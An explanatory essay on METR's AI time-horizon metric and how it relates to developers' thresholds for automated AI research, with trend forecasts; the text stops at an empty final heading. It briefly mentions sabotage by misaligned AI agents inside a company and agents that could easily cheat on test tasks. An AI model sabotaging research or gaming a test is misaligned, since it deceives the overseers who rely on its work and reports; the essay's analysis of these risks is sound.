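# From AI task horizons to automated AI research: what length of task would mark the threshold

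## What a task-completion time horizon measures

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need for them. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forecasters rely heavily on these figures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best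 benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

One use of the time horizon is to judge how close AI has come to automating AI research. Many developers have promised to let measured capabilities decide which safety measures they apply, and some have set a threshold at or near the point where AI could do a junior AI researcher's job. A model with a 50% horizon of forty hours, a week of that researcher's time, may not be close to that point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's method of calculating the horizon helps explain how a model could have a forty-hour horizon and still fall short of that standard.

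### From timed tasks to a curve

METR begins with a set of tasks, each with written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. It pays people with the right background to attempt them and records how long the successful attempts take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of those times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some people take many times longer than others, and the geometric mean keeps their times from dominating the figure, as METR researcher David Rein explains in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

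Next, an agent attempts every task. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands on a computer and see the results. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR ran each task about eight times in the original paper and six times in later work. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, and if a task gives a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human level. On its eight-hour research tasks, for example, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

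The last step is to fit a curve to these results, with the agent's success rate on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. On a logarithmic scale the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. The curve is a logistic one:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent completes it. The agent's 50% horizon is h50, in the same unit as t, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A logistic regression finds the values of h50 and b that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h50, the bracketed fraction is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b.

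An agent with an h50 of four hours and a b of 1 has a predicted success rate of 94% on a fifteen-minute task, 80% on a one-hour task, 50% at four hours, 20% at sixteen hours and 9% at forty. Its 80% horizon is one hour. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon for any success rate p as h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1.

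The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty varies with human time. The estimated relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is mildly reassuring for models with horizons of many hours, since the assumption roughly holds in that range, though few tasks that long exist to check it.

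METR has an empirical reason for measuring difficulty by length. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under 4 minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks above about 4 hours. METR interpreted this to mean that agents fail more often at stringing many steps together than for lack of the skill to do single steps. Filan objected to Rein that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that difficulty for people is a separate axis. He said METR wants to factor expertise out because models already solve olympiad mathematics but struggle with errands, and he offered the number of actions a task requires as a rough intuition for what length captures.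 A horizon of forty hours is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can solve research problems that are hard for some reason other than the number of steps.

### Whose hours they are

For the original paper, METR collected over 800 human attempts, called baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Its own staff did the very short tasks in a web application that could time them accurately. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

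METR computes task lengths from successful attempts only, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. It excludes failures because many contractors gave up early, as the pay scheme gave them an incentive to move on. But excluding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

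Unfamiliarity, by contrast, makes tasks count as longer. A contractor who has never seen a codebase is slower than the person who maintains it, so a task can count as two hours long when the maintainer would need much less. Even on tasks designed to need little background, Kwa and colleagues saw baseliners spend over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

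Another result is a reason not to treat the hours as a direct comparison with people. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the human attempts and got a human horizon of around one and a half hours. One would expect about eight, since METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, because of the same problems with pay and early quitting, so a model with a horizon above 1.5 hours does not necessarily outperform a professional.

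### The tasks, and why they lean towards AI research

METR's suite of March 2025, TH1 for short, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with lengths from one minute to thirty hours. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, supplied seven, all rated at eight hours. The remaining 66, the Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take between one and thirty seconds; METR wrote them so that it could place models as weak as GPT-2 on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

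| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

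The RE-Bench problems come closest to what an AI researcher does. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. In another, it has to find the best trade-off between model size and training steps for a large training run, using only much smaller runs as evidence. There are only seven such problems, however, so the headline figure is mostly a horizon for software work in general. In TH1 they were also harder for models than the rest of the longer tasks, with o3 passing 40% of its attempts on them and 65% on HCAST.

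Rein gave Filan three reasons for choosing these fields: the dangers METR worries about most depend on AI's abilities in software, cybersecurity and AI research; developers put most of their effort there; and a program can check the answers, which it cannot easily do for a short story. He accepted the objection that this choice overstates what AI can do in other fields. That is less of a problem for measuring progress towards automated AI research, since the tasks at least come from relevant fields. Requiring automatic scoring matters more, because it excludes problems where part of the work is deciding what a good result would be.

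Long tasks were scarce from the start. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in TH1 were between one and four hours long, the range the best models' time horizons moved through during 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1) and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. It later added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A third suite (TH2) followed in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue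 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Common misreadings

A forty-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human forty hours, though people often read it as meaning that the agent can work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. In a separate note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier failures can understand.

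An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. The agent in the worked example fails one in five tasks that are a quarter as long as its horizon. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR tested this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, by looking at its results on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its apparent unreliability therefore comes from a fixed set of things it cannot do, and running it again will not help with those.

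Converting a time horizon into a share of jobs, or of the tasks within one job, that AI can automate takes further assumptions. The misreading with the largest consequences is that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate every job done in eight-hour days. METR rejects this reading on its results page because its timings reflect people new to the work, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

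### The inference in five premises

To conclude from a model's time horizon that it can do a junior AI researcher's job, one needs all of the following.

1. The job can be described as tasks of some length. Someone has to be able to divide a researcher's months into units like the ones METR times, each with a beginning, an end and a way to tell whether it succeeded.

2. The trend is known. The horizon of the best models, and the time it takes to double, must be certain enough to say where AI stands now and when it will reach a given length.

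3. The success rate is high enough. At the 50% horizon half of the attempts fail, and somebody has to notice which half. Whether the 50% or the 80% figure is the right one depends on what a failure costs and how easily a person or another program can catch it.

4. Test tasks stand for real ones. An agent that completes a self-contained, automatically scored task of eight hours must also be able to complete eight hours' worth of the work that a laboratory actually hands out, with its vague goals and its dependence on what colleagues already know.

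5. Some length covers the job. There must be a horizon beyond which nothing important in the job remains out of reach, either because the job contains hardly any longer tasks or because the longer ones break up into pieces that the agent can manage. Without such a length, the horizon could go on doubling and a part of the job would still need a person.

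## What would count as automating an entry-level AI researcher

Matching a time horizon to an AI researcher's job requires deciding what automating the job would mean. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median estimate of how long it will take to arrive.

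People often conflate three achievements: completing assigned research tasks, replacing a researcher so that the company could leave the post empty and lose nothing, and speeding up AI research as a whole. Any of these can happen without the others. Agents might complete thousands of tasks a week without replacing anyone, because each researcher uses them to run more experiments. They might replace every junior researcher but hardly change the pace of progress, because computing power limits it. The pace might also double while the company keeps hiring juniors.

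### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, set a single threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate" the job of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, or if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". Effective scaling is the growth in training computation, adjusted for better algorithms and other improvements that make computation more effective.

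On 31 March 2025, Anthropic split the junior researcher's job and dramatic acceleration into separate levels. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they are AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, respectively. For AI R&D-5, effective training compute would have to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold is 35 squared, or about a thousandfold.

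At AI R&D-4, the company worried mainly about sabotage by AI systems working inside it. An agent that does a junior researcher's job has the same opportunities to do harm as a junior researcher, even if it doesn't speed up research. The company promised a written case that it had found and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. At AI R&D-5, it also expected to need protection against states stealing its models.

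The detailed definition of AI R&D-4 is the same single sentence. It doesn't list duties or specify a task length or success rate. "Remote-only" limits the comparison to what a person can do through a computer, and "fully" excludes a model that does most but not all of the job.

The policy does use hours in an earlier test. Anthropic said it could rule out both levels by checking for a weaker ability, autonomously carrying out "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The hours are how long a human expert in the field would take. A model that fails this checkpoint is too weak to be a junior researcher and needs no further testing. Once a model passed, Anthropic was to begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed by then to have, or nearly have, security good enough to stop thieves who lack a state's resources. Eight hours was therefore the point at which that testing would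 start, not Anthropic's estimate of the horizon an automated junior researcher would have.

The checkpoint also does not translate directly into a time horizon, because Anthropic gave no success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was just inside the checkpoint's range of task lengths, but its 80% horizon would have been only about half an hour if the usual gap between the two held. "A wide range" is equally vague, since a model can do well on average and still fail every task of some particular kind.

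### From the job to the pace of progress

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the entry-level researcher as a benchmark. Its new threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large and excellent research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold, which depends on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has, so a model could cross it without matching any particular employee.

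The working test lasted less than six weeks before version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it in April with two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the rate of AI progress doubles compared with what Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

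A company could meet the April version of the doubling test without any visible acceleration. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI restored the old rate, progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI but no faster than before. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, rules out this case by requiring that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic explained that if progress is steady, one could reasonably expect the trend to continue instead of speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

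Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' gain, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

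Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, carries the calculation on to researchers' labour. On her assumptions algorithmic progress has to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

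With experiment compute unchanged, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, but she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. She means it as if each researcher could do ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times the staff, she says, would achieve far less.

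If agents doing junior researchers' work double a company's effective labour, the same model implies that algorithmic progress runs √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If training compute contributes half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's example, and grows no faster than before, overall progress speeds up by only about a fifth. A company could therefore meet the 2025 definition of AI R&D-4 and still be far from meeting the 2026 test of doubled progress, so the two thresholds need not correspond to the same task horizon.

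### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could reach this level by helping researchers without replacing any of them, and the assistant described is well above entry level.

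OpenAI's "Critical" level stands for fully automated AI research, and the company gave two signs of it. The early sign is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is sustaining, for several months, a pace at which a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). OpenAI promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's test requires a doubling and OpenAI's a factor of five, and they use different baselines, so the same year of research could meet one test but not the other.

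A critique from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defined a superhuman research scientist. Models already beat people at many narrow tasks, and the framework has no criterion for distinguishing that from being a better scientist. This gap is serious because it leaves only the late sign to measure, and by then research would have been running at five times its old speed for months. The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it.

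In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated research intern, which is not part of the framework. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has reached that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Although "intern" is the name of a job, the definition covers only tasks that someone else has defined. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By these definitions, OpenAI can have an automated intern even if no company has automated an entry-level researcher.

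Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers machine-learning research alongside misalignment, with separate levels for speeding up research and for automating it. In the 2025 text, a model reaches the first level when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. This is a higher bar than replacing one junior employee, because a whole team includes senior members. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes speeding up research from end to end, which it did not find to any significant degree, from automating some components with people still involved.

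### Cotra's dismissal test

By Cotra's own definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Planned Obsolescence calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and Cotra uses three milestones to show where the threshold lies.

AI research reaches Cotra's first milestone, adequacy, when AI agents left alone can make any progress at all. In every large industry so far, output would fall to zero if all the people left. Tractors have made farms far more productive, for example, but they produce nothing without farmers. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people would. At supremacy, research would go faster without people, just as a chess computer now plays better without a human partner. Cotra places her 25% test somewhat beyond parity.

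The farming example also shows why AI's usefulness is poor evidence that it can replace people. Even if the harvest would fall by 90% without tractors, there would be no harvest at all without farmers. When Cotra wrote this, she thought AI had not yet reached adequacy at AI research and expected agents on their own to get badly stuck within weeks, though she was not sure. Nobody is likely to test this, since a company gains nothing by handing its research to agents that can barely keep it going.

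### Which definitions contain hours

| Definition | What it is about | Human working time in the wording | What a conversion would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of October 2024 | Tasks | 2 to 8 hours of an expert | A success rate and a required breadth |
| Entry-level researcher threshold, a separate level since March 2025 | One job | None | The length of everything in the job, and how reliable the work must be |
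| "High" self-improvement, April 2025 | Help to researchers | None | How much a good human assistant adds to a researcher's output |
| "Critical" self-improvement, April 2025 | A superhuman scientist, or five times the pace of 2024 | None | A measure of scientific skill, or the steps from tasks to pace |
| Full substitution, April 2026 | All research jobs at one company | None | The same as for one job, for senior staff too, plus costs |
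| Doubled progress, July 2026 | The pace of research | None | The steps from tasks to labour and from labour to pace |
| Automated research intern, September 2026 | Tasks | "A few days" of a skilled researcher | A success rate and how much direction is allowed |
| Dismissal of all technical staff, 2026 | Research without people | None | How agents do when nobody assigns or corrects their work |

Only the checkpoint and the intern definitions specify a task length, and both are about completing tasks. For the intern, OpenAI counts the time of a skilled researcher, who may well know the code and the project already, while METR counts a newcomer's time. A task that takes three working days, or 24 hours, by OpenAI's count could therefore be considerably longer by METR's. The best models of November 2026 have 50% horizons of around forty hours, but this does not necessarily mean they can complete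 such tasks half the time. The definition's phrase "including" tasks of a few days also doesn't specify how many of those tasks the system must complete.

To apply the job definitions, someone would have to break the job down into tasks. The definitions about pace would also require estimates of how much labour the automated tasks free up, what researchers do with it, and how far computing power limits the result.

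### What the job consists of

Official job statistics are too coarse for such a breakdown. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. The first is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe most of the job. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore proposed a finer list, with over sixty tasks in six groups:

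- *Decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- *Design* research ideas and engineering plans.
- *Build* code and datasets.
- *Run* training and tests, and keep the hardware and services working.
- *Analyze* experiments, models and outside work.
- *Communicate* findings, feedback and decisions.

They split a task further whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt.

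METR's suites mostly test building, running and analysing after the decisions have been made. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model, which makes a good test task, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear measure of success. Agent use inside companies is similarly uneven. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use into Epoch AI's groups and found that every group grew between January and August 2026. Code was the largest group in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

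Tasks that take few of a researcher's hours can still be a large part of the job. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they work. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, which seemed to take little time compared with carrying out the ideas. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow, and this remained a core part of their work as they became more senior. An agent that took over the engineering would therefore take over most of the hours, but people would still make the decisions that determine whether the engineering is useful.

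The researchers also disagreed about how much time a given skill would save them. Owen asked them to imagine an agent that could replace a language model's attention mechanism with a more efficient variant, then retrain and test the model. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on such variants, said this would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save hours or days in a project of many months. The length of a job's tasks also depends on how the work is divided. That month of work could count as a single 160-hour task, which is longer than a model's forty-hour horizon, or as twenty one-day tasks that fall within it.

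These interviews are from August 2024, and only two of the eight interviewees expected agents to be implementing experiments from plain descriptions within five years. OpenAI reported that ability two years later. The interviewees' account of how research time is spent and which decisions matter does not depend on that forecast.

### Three hard cases

An agent could complete every task it receives but never notice when the task itself is wrong. If a researcher asked it to compare two training methods using data that contained the test questions, it would run the comparison flawlessly and name a winner, but the result would be worthless. This agent would still meet OpenAI's definition of an intern, under which people provide the direction. It would also lose no points on METR's task suites, provided that METR's instructions and scoring agree.

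It is less clear whether the agent meets Anthropic's entry-level threshold. A company that hires a junior researcher hopes they will point out when a dataset looks odd, and on that view the agent has not fully automated the work. But one could reply that many juniors miss such things and their supervisors catch them. Anthropic never said how good a junior it had in mind, so its wording allows either reading. I would side with the stricter view, because catching a bad assignment early is part of what makes a researcher easier to supervise than a program. The agent clearly fails Cotra's test, since nobody remains to give it a better task.

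Suppose agents do 95% of the tasks and a person does the rest. If the person's tasks made up a share *h* of the original working time, research labour can speed up by at most 1/*h*, even if the agents' part takes no time. The limit is a factor of 20 if those tasks took 5% of the original time, and about 3.3 if they took 30%. Cotra's rough figure of ten for doubled progress lies between the two, so automating 95% of tasks could be enough for Anthropic's 2026 test or fall well short of it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

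Agents that can do 95% of the work would fail both the entry-level threshold and the substitution test, because both require full replacement. They could well meet OpenAI's "High" level, since few human assistants take over that much of anyone's work. Whether they pass the dismissal test depends on what the remaining 5% contains. They might manage without writing up results, but progress could stop if they can't choose which experiments to run.

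The third case is a junior job that changes once agents do the coding. There are signs of this at OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human research work could shift towards checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. A junior researcher hired in 2027 might spend most of the week doing this checking.

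"The work of an entry-level researcher" could mean the work juniors did in 2024 or the work they do now. Under the first meaning, agents could automate all of it while the company keeps hiring juniors to do something else. Under the second, the threshold moves each time agents take over a task, because the company gives its people the work that agents still do badly. Anthropic did not say which year's job it meant. OpenAI's "High" level compares researchers with their own work in 2024, and the tests of pace also have historical baselines.

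A fixed date suits a time horizon better, because one can in principle list the tasks a junior researcher did in 2024 and time people doing them. Those timings become harder to collect as fewer researchers do such work by hand. They would also leave out checking agents' work, which juniors hardly did in 2024 but which a company would still need someone or something to do.

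## How fast the horizon is growing and how precisely it is known

Anyone comparing a researcher's job with AI's time horizon needs to know how long the best models' horizon is and how quickly it is growing. METR estimates the growth by plotting the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth:

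h(T) = h0 × 2^(T/D)

Here h(T) is the horizon T months after a starting date, h0 is the horizon on that date, and D is the doubling time in months. D sets the slope of the line, and h0 sets its level. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months and about 10 for one of 3.6 months. After two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and about 100 hours at the faster one.

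### METR's estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It recalculated the trend in January 2026, when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1, and again in November, when it added TH2. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, first estimate | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
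| TH1, as of January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1, with TH1 figures for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

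METR rounds 196 days to 7 months, although it is closer to six and a half. The last row comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal, citing The Information, gives the figure of 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The newest measurements therefore continue the faster trend of recent years, with no clear sign that it has sped up further.

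### Why the estimates changed

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. On TH1.1, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 if the trend line starts in 2023 instead of 2019, and to 89 if it starts in 2024. A line fitted to all the years averages a slow early period with a fast later one.

Starting the trend later also leaves fewer models to fit. METR re-estimated only 14 models for TH1.1, 11 of them state of the art at release, and published no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. It concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but not much faster. Five months later, METR's estimate for 2024 onwards was 109 days on the old suite, well below both yearly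 figures. Over such short periods, a few new models or a different way of fitting the line can change the estimate considerably.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For trends starting in 2023, the switch from TH1 to TH1.1 alone shortened it from 165 days to 131. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The trend became steeper because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, near its start, fell by 57% and 35% on the new suite, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also changed the software that runs the tests, but a comparison of five models under both systems showed that this explained little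 of the difference.

The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so chance alone should have produced a smaller difference.

The reasoning models that developers began releasing in late 2024 could plausibly explain a real acceleration. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. The method suits work that a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests, and METR's suites consist largely of such work. Horizons on these tasks may therefore have grown faster than AI's ability to do research that is harder to score.

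### Will the faster rate last?

The argument for a slowdown is that companies cannot keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computation. Some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time to return to about 7 months in 2026 or 2027.

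Measurements from late 2026 allow a rough check on the growth rate. TH1.1 gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 7 months, the best model a year later would have reached about 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly 4 months. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours, and that uncertainty alone allows doubling times from about 3 to 7 months. A return to the old 7-month rate by November 2026 looks unlikely, but a comparison of two models cannot rule it out.

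Cotra's forecasts illustrate the opposite error, revising too far after one surprising model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts her January prediction that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Cotra then raised her guess to over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it. November's figure of about 40 hours is closer to her January forecast than to the revised one.

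The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this with access to the company's internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

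Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the feedback loop. He accepts that progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about that bottleneck, but he thinks a shortage could still slow research later. He also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

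METR's horizon measurements do not clearly show such a doubling of pace. The assessment of Anthropic relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. If each point on that index corresponded to a fixed number of horizon doublings, doubling the pace would halve the horizon's doubling time to less than 2 months. The step from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra suggests a doubling time of about 4 months. The two results may still be compatible. GPT-6 Astra comes from a different company, and the assessment's interval includes a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which the noise in the horizon data could easily hide.

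*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses evidence from real work to argue that the trend overstates progress. It reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks differ greatly from METR's. The objection is therefore stronger against applying METR's growth rate to research jobs than against the growth rate itself.

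The shape of the past trend does not resolve the disagreement. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever more steeply towards a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of levelling off, and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Using the larger TH1.1 dataset, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four trend models that fit the past about equally well but predict very different futures. Arguments about whether the fast rate will last therefore have to rest on what causes progress, such as computing power and the use of AI in research.

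### How uncertain the level is

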